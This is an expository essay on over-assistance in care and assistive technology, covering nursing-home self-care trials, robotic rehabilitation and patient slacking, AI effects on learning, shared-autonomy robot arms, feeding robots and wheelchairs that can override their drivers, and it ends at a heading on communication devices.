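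The habit Baltes described is still common. In Dutch nursing homes, observers found that nurses helped with or took over daily activities in more than 95% of instances (Bleijlevens, de Man-van Ginkel and colleagues, 2026, *Process-evaluation alongside a cluster-randomized trial examining the effectiveness of the ‘SELF-program’*). The SELF-program is a 14-week course that tries to change this. Nurses attend sessions about why they take over and practise encouraging residents, who are played by actors.

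Vluggen, Metzelthin and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of the "SELF-program" in Dutch Nursing Home Care*, report the main results from 28 wards, with 287 nurses and 241 residents. Half the wards received the course, and nurses there encouraged residents more, by about half a standard deviation just after the course and a little over a third six months later. Their residents' ability to look after themselves declined slightly more slowly than other residents', but the difference could have been due to chance.

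Researchers measured the nurses' behaviour with a questionnaire, and people who have just taken a course on encouraging residents may well say they do it even if they don't. Average attendance was only 60%. In interviews, Bleijlevens and colleagues heard that some nurses still took over because they lacked time, staff or motivation. An aide who has to get eight people up before breakfast has a good reason to do up their buttons herself. However, *A multi-center trial-based economic evaluation of the SELF-program* found that total costs to society over six months were lower than with usual care.

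Staff in four Dutch nursing homes used to serve residents ready-made sandwiches at breakfast, with no choice of filling. In a new routine, they put out baskets of bread, several fillings and pots of coffee and tea. Bleijlevens, den Ouden and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a Nursing Intervention on Physical Activity and Independence*, analysed video recordings of 104 residents and found that they did more for themselves and talked more with each other. The homes needed no extra staff or money. The researchers found no change in how staff behaved towards residents, so the improvement probably came from the new way of serving breakfast. The homes were not randomised, and the study doesn't show that making sandwiches helped residents keep the ability to do so. But residents gained a choice of filling, which was worth having whatever happened to their skills.

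The results elsewhere are mixed:

- **Hospitals.** Boltz, Mogle and colleagues (2023), in *Testing an Intervention to Improve Posthospital Outcomes in Persons Living With Dementia*, involved families in function-focused care for 455 patients with dementia. The odds that patients had returned to their earlier level of daily functioning by six months were 2.4 times higher than in the comparison group. Relatives supplied these ratings, though, and many of them had taken part in the programme. Wrist monitors detected no difference in moderate physical activity.
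- **Assisted living.** In 85 American communities with 794 residents, those in the programme lost less function over a year, as Boltz (2021), in *The Impact of FFC-AL-EIT on Resident and Setting Outcomes*, reports.
- **Nursing home residents with dementia.** A six-month Dutch trial with 87 residents found that encouraging self-care had no effect on how well they managed daily activities, according to *What do we know about nursing practice in relation to functional ability*.
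- **People's own homes.** *The components and effects of home rehabilitation on activities of daily living*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled two reablement trials with 291 people. Participants rated how well they performed tasks they had chosen, on a ten-point scale. Reablement raised the ratings by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

Reviews disagree as well. *Effects on clients' daily functioning and common features of reablement interventions* (Buma, Vluggen and colleagues, 2022) notes that four earlier reviews found benefits for daily functioning and one found none. It attributes the disagreement partly to reviewers defining reablement differently.

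Carers can learn to take over less, but the benefit to residents' abilities is often too small to detect. One explanation is that many residents have conditions that get worse whatever the staff do. People who have just lost function in hospital may have more to regain, which would fit the better result there. Or the courses may have changed what nurses said more than what they did. The trials don't support the strong claim that care homes create most of the disability they treat.

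### Why patients slack when a robot helps

Rehabilitation engineers can study over-assistance more precisely because a robot records how hard it pushes. After a stroke, a patient may practise walking or reaching while strapped into a machine that guides the leg or arm. Therapists have long tried to give only as much physical help as the patient needs. Engineers call the automatic version "assist-as-needed" control.

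The reason for this is "slacking", which Reinkensmeyer (2026) defines in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in a movement is small. Patients can slack without being lazy or even aware of it. According to *Neuromotor recovery from stroke*, researchers can explain how people adapt to a robot's forces by assuming that people try to keep a combination of error and effort low. If the movement is already accurate, the nervous system can save effort.

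Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, turned this into a model. On each step, the person's muscles keep most of the force they used on the last step and add a correction for the last error. The robot does the same:

- patient's next force = (patient's retention × last force) + (patient's gain × error)
- robot's next force = (robot's retention × last force) + (robot's gain × error)

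Retention is the share of the last force that carries over, and gain is how strongly each responds to an error. The patient's retention is below 1, so effort fades unless errors keep renewing it. Emken and colleagues also include the leg's stiffness and a term for changes in the impairment, but a simpler version that measures error as missing force is enough to show the problem.

Suppose a step requires 12 units of force. The error is 12 minus the force the patient and the robot supply together. Let the patient's retention be 0.95 and both gains 0.2.

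In the first case, the robot never relaxes. Its retention is 1, so it keeps all of its last force and adds more whenever there is an error. Its force can settle only when the error is zero. But with no error, the patient's next force is just 0.95 times the last one, so it can settle only at zero, and the robot supplies all 12 units. The same happens with any other positive gains, as long as the patient's retention is below 1 and the forces settle.

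This takes time, and at first the help seems to work. If both start from zero, the patient's force rises to almost 5 units on the seventh step, when the error has fallen to about 1. A therapist who checked then would see the patient working and stepping accurately. By the hundredth step, the patient supplies only about 0.6 units, although the leg moves even more accurately.

If the robot instead relaxes, with a retention of 0.8, the forces settle when each side gains exactly what it loses at each step. The patient loses 5% of their force and gains 0.2 times the error, so the patient's force is four times the error. The robot loses 20% of its force and also gains 0.2 times the error, so its force equals the error. The two forces and the error add up to six times the error, and this total must be 12. The error is therefore 2, the patient supplies 8 units and the robot supplies 2.

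| Robot's retention | Patient's force | Robot's force | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 9.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.98 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |

A robot with a retention of 0.98 still ends up doing most of the work, because it relaxes more slowly than the patient. With equal gains, the patient does more than the robot only if the robot's retention is lower than the patient's. Emken and colleagues also conclude that the robot must relax faster than the person. They designed their robot to minimise a weighted sum of the person's error and its own force. As long as force has any weight in that sum, the robot's retention equals the person's divided by a number greater than 1.

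Errors early in training can be dangerous or discouraging, especially when the patient is learning to walk, so there is reason to use a robot even though the patient in the table works hardest alone. In the same example, the error on the third step is 7.8 units without a robot and 4.9 with the relaxing one.

The researchers tested their controller on ten people without impairments, who walked on a treadmill while the robot pushed one leg upwards to imitate an injury. The controller limited large errors while the walkers learned to resist the push. Everyone's steps vary a little, and a robot that responds to every variation never completely stops helping. Emken and colleagues therefore made theirs ignore normal variation, which allowed its help to fade to nothing. They describe the experiment as at best a "starting framework" for treating patients, since adapting to a push for a few minutes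 is different from recovering from a stroke.

Some evidence comes from patients. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes stroke patients who slacked, letting a robot do most of the work of lifting their arms. When engineers made the robot's force fade, patients worked harder with little increase in error. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, a 2026 paper, cites an analysis in which patients who slacked more recovered less. This is a correlation, and worse injuries might explain both. Patients also don't always slack. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, two patients trained with a robot that adjusted its help to their performance, and the help with keeping their movements smooth did not grow over five trials.

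### Robots compared with therapists

Patients who train with robots mostly do no worse than those who train with therapists, which suggests that slacking doesn't badly harm recovery. In *Robot-Assisted Therapy for Long-Term Upper-Limb Impairment after Stroke* (2010), Albert Lo and colleagues studied 127 people, comparing robot training with usual care and with equally intensive training from a therapist. After 12 weeks, the robot and therapist groups differed by only 0.14 points on a 66-point scale of arm movement.

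The largest trial, *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke* (Helen Rodgers and colleagues, 2019), assigned 770 British patients to robot-assisted training, equally frequent extra sessions with a therapist, or usual care. At three months, 44% of the robot group had reached the trial's target for improved arm function, compared with 50% of the extra therapy group and 42% of the usual care group. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the trial showed no clear benefit or harm from the robot.

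Research on walking has found a clearer difference. In 2008 George Hornby and colleagues compared robot-assisted with therapist-assisted treadmill training in 48 people who could already walk after a stroke. The robot guided the legs throughout, while the therapists helped only as much as necessary. Walking speed improved by 0.07 metres per second with the robot and by 0.13 with therapists.

Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a walking robot, which did not actively address slacking. In the other, the robot moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive. The slacking theory would predict both results, but Reinkensmeyer helped develop it, and two trials are not many. The trials also compared whole treatments, so other differences may have affected the results. A better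 test would give patients the same robot for the same number of hours and vary only whether its help fades.

The null results suggest that a machine can give a lot of physical help without making recovery worse, if patients keep trying. They also suggest that preventing slacking is not enough to produce a large recovery. Reinkensmeyer thinks the amount of practice needed for more than a modest improvement in hand function is "all but impossible" in current rehabilitation services.

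### Do people learn less with AI?

A student who pastes a problem into a chatbot and copies out the answer is much like the patient on the hundredth step. The work looks accurate, but the student has contributed almost nothing to it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that using AI this way can reduce learning, and that the effect depends heavily on what the AI is designed to do.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version that had teachers' solutions and gave hints without revealing the answer. A third group had only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot group scored 48% higher than the third group, and the tutor group scored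 127% higher.

Then all the students took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never used one. There was no significant difference for those who had used the tutoring version. The hints had prevented the harm, but although these students did far better during practice, they did no better in the exam. The ordinary chatbot was right only about half the time. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove one source of harm but also give students less reason to check the answers.

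Adults at work show a similar effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance. Programmers who handed the work over to the AI scored worst, while those who asked it to explain things scored about as well as people without it. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable and would have done well anyway.

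Both experiments tested people soon after they encountered new material, so the results show that people learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the AI did cause it, experienced specialists were affected within a few months.

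AI can also help people learn more. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, gave 194 Harvard physics students both lessons from a specially designed AI tutor and lessons in class. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The tutor gave them one step at a time and was built to make them think before it explained. The study didn't compare the tutor with working alone, and it tested students straight after the lessons.

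None of these experiments was designed to study disabled people, but their results may apply to a man who is relearning how to plan his week after a brain injury. An AI system could write the whole plan for him, or it could ask what has to happen on Monday and offer a suggestion only when he gets stuck. Being asked is probably better for him if he wants to plan for himself again, but he may reasonably prefer a finished plan if he only wants to get to his appointments.

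### Abilities that will not return

The argument against too much help applies only when a person can keep or regain the ability, and often they can't. A robot that supplies all the force is a poor trainer for someone who could learn to walk again, but a machine that does all the work without error is a very good device for someone with a permanently paralysed leg. A blind person doesn't lose any sight by having a phone read out a label, and someone who cannot walk doesn't lose any walking practice by using a powered wheelchair.

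Knowing what to do is harder when recovery is uncertain. Reinkensmeyer describes a major trial of intensive hand training after stroke that admitted only people who could already extend their fingers by 10 degrees. In a later analysis of that trial, people with poor proprioception, the sense of where one's body is, had only a 20% probability of a worthwhile improvement. People with poor finger proprioception also gained nothing from intensive training with his group's robot. About half of people who have had a stroke have some deficit in finger proprioception. If a clinic withholds help from all its patients in the hope that effort will restore their hands, many of them will make the effort without recovering.

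These predictions apply to particular kinds of training, and better training may be developed. Reinkensmeyer finds it unsatisfactory to leave out people with severe paralysis, and his group has built an arm support that lets them practise in their wheelchairs. Patients using it made about 300 extra movements a day without direct supervision. But nobody should have to go without a usable device while they wait for an ability that may never return, since a person can practise with a weak hand for half an hour and still use a machine to eat lunch.

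People may also decide that an ability isn't worth the work of keeping it. Buma and colleagues use a definition of reablement that includes helping people to reach their own goals and reducing their need for long-term services. These aims conflict for a woman who would rather save her strength for her grandchildren than spend an hour dressing, because accepting help serves her goal but doesn't reduce her need for services. If the service counts only the hours of care it saves, it will push her to dress herself. To decide sensibly, she needs to know whether she is likely to lose the ability, whether she could get it back, and what would happen if the help stopped.

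## How much control do people want over an assistive robot?

A robot arm mounted on a wheelchair can pick up a cup for someone whose arms have been paralysed for twenty years. Practice is unlikely to restore the lost movement, but it still matters who directs the robot. Engineers can build an arm that the user steers the whole way, one that fetches the cup after a single click, or something in between.

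Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2024), in *Physically Assistive Robots*, reviewed 87 papers on robots that fetch, feed, dress or guide people. They found that users often want to choose the robot's goal and to be able to stop it at any time. Users agree much less about who should control the robot's movements. Half of the papers included no disabled participants, so many findings describe the preferences of people who may never need such a robot.

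### Levels of autonomy

A robot's autonomy is the extent to which it can sense its surroundings, plan and act to reach a goal. Researchers often define levels of autonomy by asking who does each of these jobs. For fetching a mug, the main levels are:

| Level | What the user does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Finds the mug, plans the route and steers every movement | Moves as the user directs |
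| Shared autonomy | Steers towards the mug | Steers as well, towards the object it predicts the user wants |
| Supervised autonomy | Selects the mug, and perhaps how to grip it | Plans the route and moves |
| Full autonomy | Asks for a drink, or does nothing | Finds the mug and does the rest |

Researchers use these labels inconsistently. In one study of feeding robots, people using "full autonomy" could still choose each piece of fruit. Comparing what people did in each study is safer than comparing the labels.

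Teleoperation gives users the most control over movement, but it is hard work. A gripper can move in three directions and rotate in three ways, while many disabled people can use only a two-way joystick or a straw that they sip and puff on, so they have to keep switching modes, for example from moving the gripper sideways to tilting it. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a man who had used a robot arm with no automatic features. He said that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes. The researchers' own feeding robot took a minute and a half.

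A robotic arm can be worth having even if it is hard to use. *Clinical Activities*, from the Assistive Robotics Lab at the University of Central Florida, describes a trial with eight people with multiple sclerosis who lived in a care facility. Before training, they did everyday tasks faster without the arm than with it. After six weeks of training, seven of them could use the arm to do a task with a television remote control that none of them could do without it.

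### How a person and a machine share one movement

In shared autonomy, the user and the machine both contribute to controlling the same action. The system therefore needs a rule for combining their commands, which engineers call arbitration. The usual rule is a weighted average:

command = (1 − α) × user's input + α × machine's input

The weight α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the user has full control of the movement, and at 1 the machine does.

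Suppose a woman wants a mug that is straight in front of the gripper. Her hand is unsteady, so her joystick sends the arm forward at 8 centimetres per second and to the right at 4. The machine correctly predicts that she wants the mug, and its command is 10 centimetres per second straight ahead. With α at 0.5, the arm moves forward at 9 and to the right at only 2, which halves her error.

Now suppose she steers perfectly, at 10 straight ahead, but the machine predicts that she wants a box to the right of the mug. Its command is 8 to the right and 6 forward. The same rule now spoils a good movement:

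| | User's input | Machine's input | Result if α = 0.5 | Result if α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine predicts the mug | 4 right, 8 forward | 0 right, 10 forward | 2 right, 9 forward | 1 right, 9.5 forward |
| Machine predicts the box | 0 right, 10 forward | 8 right, 6 forward | 4 right, 8 forward | 6 right, 7 forward |

She can try to correct the arm by steering left. If the joystick's top speed is 10 and α is 0.5, she can push 8 to the left and 6 forward, and the arm will go straight ahead at 6. She gets her mug, but slowly and by aiming at something she doesn't want. If α is 0.75, the arm still moves right at 3.5 even when she pushes left as hard as she can. In general, if the user and the machine have the same top speed, the user can be sure of cancelling the machine's command only when α is 0.5 or less.

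Letting go of the joystick may not help either. Under the plain formula, an arm with α at 0.75 would carry on towards the box at three-quarters of the machine's chosen speed. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) avoided this in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. Their machine can change the arm's direction, but the arm moves only while the user pushes the joystick, so the user can stop it by letting go even at α = 1.

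Many systems change α during the movement, according to the machine's confidence about the goal. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, describe a common version with three settings: the confidence at which help begins, the confidence at which it reaches its maximum, and the maximum itself. Suppose help begins at a confidence of 0.3 and reaches a maximum α of 0.7 at a confidence of 0.8. At a confidence of 0.55, halfway between 0.3 and 0.8, α is 0.35.

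This protects the user only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong. Gopinath and colleagues calculate confidence from how well the user's command agrees with the machine's and how close the gripper is to the predicted object. When the woman pulls away from the box, agreement falls, which lowers the machine's confidence. But if the arm has already drifted towards the box, its closeness raises that confidence. The designer's choice of weights determines which effect is larger. Some researchers avoid predicting goals and instead train machines to preserve a person's influence over what happens next, which they call empowerment.

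In *An Approach for Online User Customization of Shared Autonomy*, Jain and Argall propose giving the user a knob, a slider or buttons to change these settings. The user could cap the machine's share of control, change how quickly it takes over, or set α directly. An occupational therapist and a man with quadriplegia advised them on the controls, because someone who cannot move their fingers would struggle to use a knob.

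### Automatic and manual arms compared

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known comparison of automatic and manual control, but it is small. Researchers in Florida recruited ten people with spinal cord injuries, injured almost 17 years earlier on average. Most could not grasp any of the six test objects unaided. The researchers randomly assigned them to use a robot arm in either manual or automatic mode. The manual group commanded each movement and rotation of the gripper. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm reached out and grasped it. Everyone had one session of one to two hours each week for three weeks.

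The automatic group was faster and needed far fewer commands, so the researchers expected it to be more satisfied. At the end, participants answered a questionnaire about the arm's effect on them, with scores from −3 to +3:

| | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 2.18 |
| Adaptability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.19 |

Both groups liked the arm. The manual group had the higher mean, but it scored lower on self-esteem, which is surprising if people were pleased to be in charge. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. If there were five people in each group, the spread of their scores implies a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is larger than the difference of 0.19. Each participant also used only one mode, so none of them could compare the two.

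The groups differed more in how they responded when things went badly. In the automatic group, needing more clicks correlated strongly with lower satisfaction (−0.9). In the manual group, the correlation was only −0.3. One unusual person could produce this result in such a small group, but there is a plausible explanation. Someone who fumbles a grasp with a joystick can see what went wrong and adjust, while someone whose automatic arm misses can do little except click again. In interviews, participants said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but also liked being in charge in manual mode.

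A longer paper, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), also covers ten users over three weeks and appears to describe the same trial. By the end, the manual and automatic groups took about the same time, although automatic control still required significantly less effort. According to the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, the manual group was as fast as the automatic group with objects at counter height but slower at fetching things from a shelf near the floor.

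Later researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from this trial than it can support. Jain and Argall cite the 2012 paper as showing that users prefer manual control for grasping. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, cite it for "significantly higher satisfaction" with manual control. The 2012 paper's own summary claims only that automation did not raise satisfaction in proportion to the effort it saved. That result is still useful, because an engineer who measured only speed and clicks would have expected users to clearly prefer the automatic arm.

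### What people choose when they can adjust the help

Gopinath and colleagues let 17 people adjust how much a robot arm helped them. Four had spinal cord injuries and 13 were uninjured. Each person tried the arm with no help and with three preset amounts, then told the operator "more", "less" or "a little more" until they were happy. They did this for two tasks, reaching to grasp an object and reaching to scoop from a bowl, which made 34 adjustments.

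In seven of the 34 cases, people were clearly slower with the setting they chose than with the maximum help, which they had already tried. Some people will therefore give up speed to keep control. But in the other 27 cases people weren't clearly slower, so the experiment doesn't show that most people would do this.

The difference between disabled and non-disabled participants may matter more. When they adjusted the help for the second task, the injured participants on average asked for more of it, while the uninjured participants asked for less, even though this made them perform worse. Steering a robot arm for an hour may be a fun challenge for someone with full use of their hands but tiring for someone without it. Four people are too few to be sure, but the result is a reason to be careful with studies that recruit only non-disabled volunteers.

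Collier and colleagues ran such a study with 24 people recruited through their university, most aged 30 or under. They warn that the results cannot be applied directly to disabled users. In the first part, participants grasped objects with the arm at various levels of α, without knowing the level. They then rated their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results, by responding to statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Ratings fell as α rose. The arm also took a shorter path when the machine had more control, so people tended to feel most in control when the arm performed worst.

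In the second part, participants set α themselves with a dial, and the researchers told them that speed did not matter. The average α was at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials, around 1 (full help) in 20% and at 0 (no help) in 5%. The dial started at 0.5 every time, and in two-thirds of trials people did not touch it once they had begun, so the 54% may not reflect a preference for equal sharing. The researchers suspect that using the dial during a task took too much concentration. Full help was more common than no help, even though people had reported feeling less in control with more help.

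Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate a user's sense of agency from the angle between the direction they push and the direction the arm moves. In the example of the mug and the box, with α at 0.5, that angle is 27 degrees when the robot has the wrong goal, but it is still 14 degrees when the robot has the right goal and is correcting the woman's unsteady hand. A robot designed to keep the angle small would give her less of the help she wants. The measure would work better if the robot also measured whether she was getting closer to the object she wanted.

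Goldau and colleagues asked disabled people more directly, at a rehabilitation and care trade fair in Düsseldorf. Twenty-four wheelchair users, nearly all with limited or no use of their arms and hands, tried a robot arm that suggested movements. Most saw the suggestions as arrows in smart glasses and could follow one or switch to another. Afterwards they rated how much automation they would like, from 0 (none) to 10 (the robot does everything). The most common answer was 5, many people chose lower numbers, and nobody chose the highest levels. They said they valued being independent of technical devices, but agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential.

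These people had just used a system halfway between manual and automatic, and they hadn't tried a fully automatic one at the fair. Many people also choose the middle of a scale when they are unsure. The participants' complaints are more informative than their ratings. Several felt uncertain about what the arm would do if they followed an arrow. They wanted the option of manual control alongside the suggestions, and a display of which object the system was aiming for. A user who can see the machine's prediction can correct it before the arm moves towards the wrong object.

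### Eating with a robot

A feeding robot brings a fork to a person's face, so mistakes matter more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested one with ten people with mobility impairments, six of whom had little or no movement below the neck. In the least autonomous version, the person chose a piece of fruit, whether the fork should spear it vertically or at a tilt, when to be fed and at what angle. Three other versions each automated one of the last three decisions. The researchers also deliberately made the robot fail in some trials to see how people would react.

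People's ratings of their control, their effort and their willingness to use the robot every day did not differ significantly between the levels of autonomy. Eight more disabled people watched videos of an actor using the robot, and again there were no significant differences. Samples this small could reveal only a large and consistent preference, and none appeared. Automating a single decision didn't seem to reduce the effort, perhaps because people still had to answer the remaining questions.

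The participants' comments show why an average preference may not mean much. One person, paralysed from the top of the neck, disliked going step by step and wanted to give one command and have the robot "decide everything else". They still wanted to control the speed, because "everyone feeds themselves in life at different speeds". Another person preferred automation but wanted the robot to ask how to proceed if it failed to pick something up. A third liked the idea of eating quietly with nobody else in the room, and for many people the choice of whether to have company at dinner matters more than controlling the angle of a fork.

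In this study, people with greater impairments gave higher ratings overall, but the difference between the two groups did not depend significantly on the robot's level of autonomy. The results therefore don't quite support Nanavati and colleagues, who cite the study as finding that people with greater impairments preferred more autonomy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people who could move more had higher expectations of the robot. Someone with fewer alternatives may be more willing to accept a flawed machine, as did one participant with a severe impairment who said that using it "totally beats going hungry".

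Participants said they would tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to deliver it properly about 25% of the time. None of them noticed an added five-second delay before it approached. They preferred to speak to the robot when eating alone and to use a tablet when eating with someone else, although a few found the tablet just as distracting.

People can keep control at the most dangerous moment if the robot moves only while they continuously signal it to. Nanavati and colleagues describe a drinking robot that approaches the person's face only while they keep facing it or pressing a sensor. The robot can do all the planning and steering, but the user can stop it by turning away or releasing the sensor.

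### Who programs the robot

These studies all treat control as divided between a user and a machine. But third parties also affect what a robot does, including the company that programs it and, increasingly, workers who operate household robots over the internet. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, tried to separate the effect of a robot's autonomy from the effect of these third parties.

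Researchers showed 21 people descriptions of four household robots. The user steered one by remote control and taught another by demonstration. A professional operator steered the third from elsewhere, and the fourth acted autonomously on the manufacturer's program. Participants rated how much agency they would feel with each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings, which predicts 3.365 for a robot that the user steers. The predicted rating drops by 0.865 if the robot acts autonomously and by 1.996 if a third party programs or operates it. If both are true, it drops by both amounts but regains 0.980, so the prediction for the manufacturer's autonomous robot is about 1.5.

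| | The user is in charge | A third party is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Robot does not act autonomously | User steers it: 3.4 | Remote operator steers it: 1.4 |
| Robot acts autonomously | User programs it: 2.5 | Manufacturer programs it: 1.5 |

Third-party control reduced the sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. Autonomy lowered the predicted rating by about 0.9 points when the user was in charge, but made almost no difference when a third party was. Putting a third party in charge instead of the user lowered the rating by 2 points for a steered robot and by 1 point for an autonomous one.

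This fits the independent living movement's view that a person can hand over a task and still direct it. A woman who teaches a robot her morning routine has decided what will happen, even if she doesn't control its arm while it works. Nanavati and colleagues describe a robot that older people could program with their own routines, such as raising its tray when the microwave was on. *Control Without Control* (2026) also argues that the usual scale from manual to automatic leaves out the important question of how people can feel in control when they aren't giving commands.

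But the experiment can't establish that programming made the difference. Participants also learned that they could take over the robot they had taught whenever they were dissatisfied, that the manufacturer's robot could start some tasks without a command, and that the remote operator could log in whenever the robot was on. They may have been responding to these details, especially the ability to take over. They only read about the robots and watched a video, and the sample was young (18 to 34) and recruited at a university. Yang and colleagues did not recruit disabled people and say that future research should.

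In the model, a participant's trust in the third party also added 1.25 points, which raised the remote operator's robot to 2.6, about the same as the robot the user had programmed. Personal assistants are third parties too, but they work for the disabled person. A remote operator works for a company, which may not give users a say in who the operator is.

Yang and colleagues also asked which robot people would choose for particular jobs. For watering plants or fetching the post, most wanted one of the two autonomous robots. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or bringing their own medicine after surgery, most put the robot they steered themselves first and the manufacturer's robot last. One wrote, "I only trust myself here". For feeding a dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, some preferred a remote operator to any autonomous robot because they wanted a human involved.

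### Evidence for more automation

Some studies have found that people want the machine to do more. Jain and Argall describe a 2011 experiment by Erkang You and Kris Hauser in which users preferred full automation for complex movements. In another experiment, by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, people preferred a robot that took over strongly when the task was hard but disagreed about what it should do when the task was easy. Gopinath and colleagues conclude from You and Hauser's results that people accepted a loss of control only when performance improved a lot. This is compatible with the preference for full automation in complex movements, because automation can improve performance more when a task is difficult.

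One experiment shows that automation can help a lot when a person's commands are hard to read. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that people control with brain signals, muscle signals and eye movements. It is intended for people with severe impairments, such as those caused by the nerve disease ALS. *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* (Setionago, 2026) reports that 30 healthy adults tested it in a virtual kitchen. With full automation, they chose a goal, such as an item of food, and the robot did the rest. This mode was the fastest and took the least mental effort, but people felt less in control. When they had to direct nearly every step, many found it tiring and did worse.

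An intermediate mode, in which people chose what to do and looked at where the robot should go, succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 66.7% for full automation. The researchers attribute this to accurate eye tracking, which made up for unreliable brain signals. With full automation, a single misread signal could presumably make the robot complete an entire unwanted task. Extra steps gave people more chances to correct the robot, so in this case more control also produced better results.

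These findings suggest that people's preferences depend on how much effort it takes them to control the robot. Someone who can use a joystick easily has little to gain from a robot that takes over, while someone who has to concentrate for several seconds to produce each command may prefer to put that effort into choosing lunch. Both could be directing their own lives, so a designer can't tell how much control a person has from α alone.

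### Wheelchairs that override the driver

Powered wheelchairs can share control with their users in similar ways. Gopinath and colleagues describe chairs that drive themselves to a destination the user selects, and others in which the user controls the speed while the chair controls the direction. A third kind normally follows the joystick but adds its own commands to avoid obstacles. In an emergency, it can block movement in the direction the user is steering.

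A machine can keep someone from hitting a wall without predicting where they are going, but it needs information about whether they want to touch something. Suppose a wheelchair limits its speed, in metres per second, to half its distance in metres from the nearest obstacle. It can approach a table at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, and slows to 5 centimetres per second when the gap is 10 centimetres. Getting that close takes about six seconds, which most drivers would probably accept. But the permitted speed reaches zero at the point of contact, so the driver can never push open a door with the chair, because its sensors treat the door as an obstacle. The driver needs a way to switch the limit off, or at least to tell the chair that this contact is intentional.

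Avoiding collisions can also make driving easier. In a 2012 evaluation by Tom Carlson and Yiannis Demiris, people driving a wheelchair without assistance had several collisions on a set route. With a system that predicted their intentions and adjusted their steering when necessary, they drove more safely and could pay less attention to driving. The evaluation doesn't show how drivers feel about a chair that overrules them.

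The argument for letting a wheelchair override its driver is strongest when the driver would otherwise have no powered chair. Some care homes don't let residents with dementia use powered wheelchairs, because they might hit someone. With a chair that refuses to run into people, a resident could decide where to go and when, but would lose control over the last half metre before a collision. The limit would also protect the other residents. The argument is weaker when a competent adult might scrape the paint on their own doorframe. If the chair prevents that too, and the driver can't turn the feature off, the driver loses control only to protect their own property.

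### Robots in people's homes

Almost all the evidence comes from people who used an unfamiliar robot for a few hours. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that researchers have put relatively few robots into homes for repeated use, and that failures in a laboratory have minor consequences. If a robot drops a cup at home, a person who can't pick up a cup can't sweep up the pieces either. The paper describes people with quadriplegia using a mobile robot at home over a longer period, both for everyday jobs and for tasks chosen to suit them. They control it through a wearable sensor that detects muscle signals, including signals for movements their paralysed limbs can no longer make.

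Experience may change how much help people want. *SAPS* (2026) describes a system that combines a person's joystick commands with those of an AI model trained in advance to control robots. One tester, a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who had been injured twenty years earlier, gave himself the highest possible rating for experience with both joysticks and robots. He preferred to steer the arm himself. He rated the workload of doing so 49% lower than the average for the other users, so the shared system could save him less effort.

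He also had no training with the shared system, and the researchers did not tell him which mode he was using. They want to find out whether he and other experts would find it easier with practice. The manual group in Florida improved considerably in three weeks, so someone's preference in the first hour may not last. A better test would be to leave a robot in people's homes for several months with every mode available, and see which they use for breakfast, for medicine and for letting in the cat.

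## Whose words are they when a machine helps someone speak?

Unlike a robot arm, which moves things for its user, a communication device speaks for them. If it predicts the wrong words, other people may believe that the user said something they never meant.

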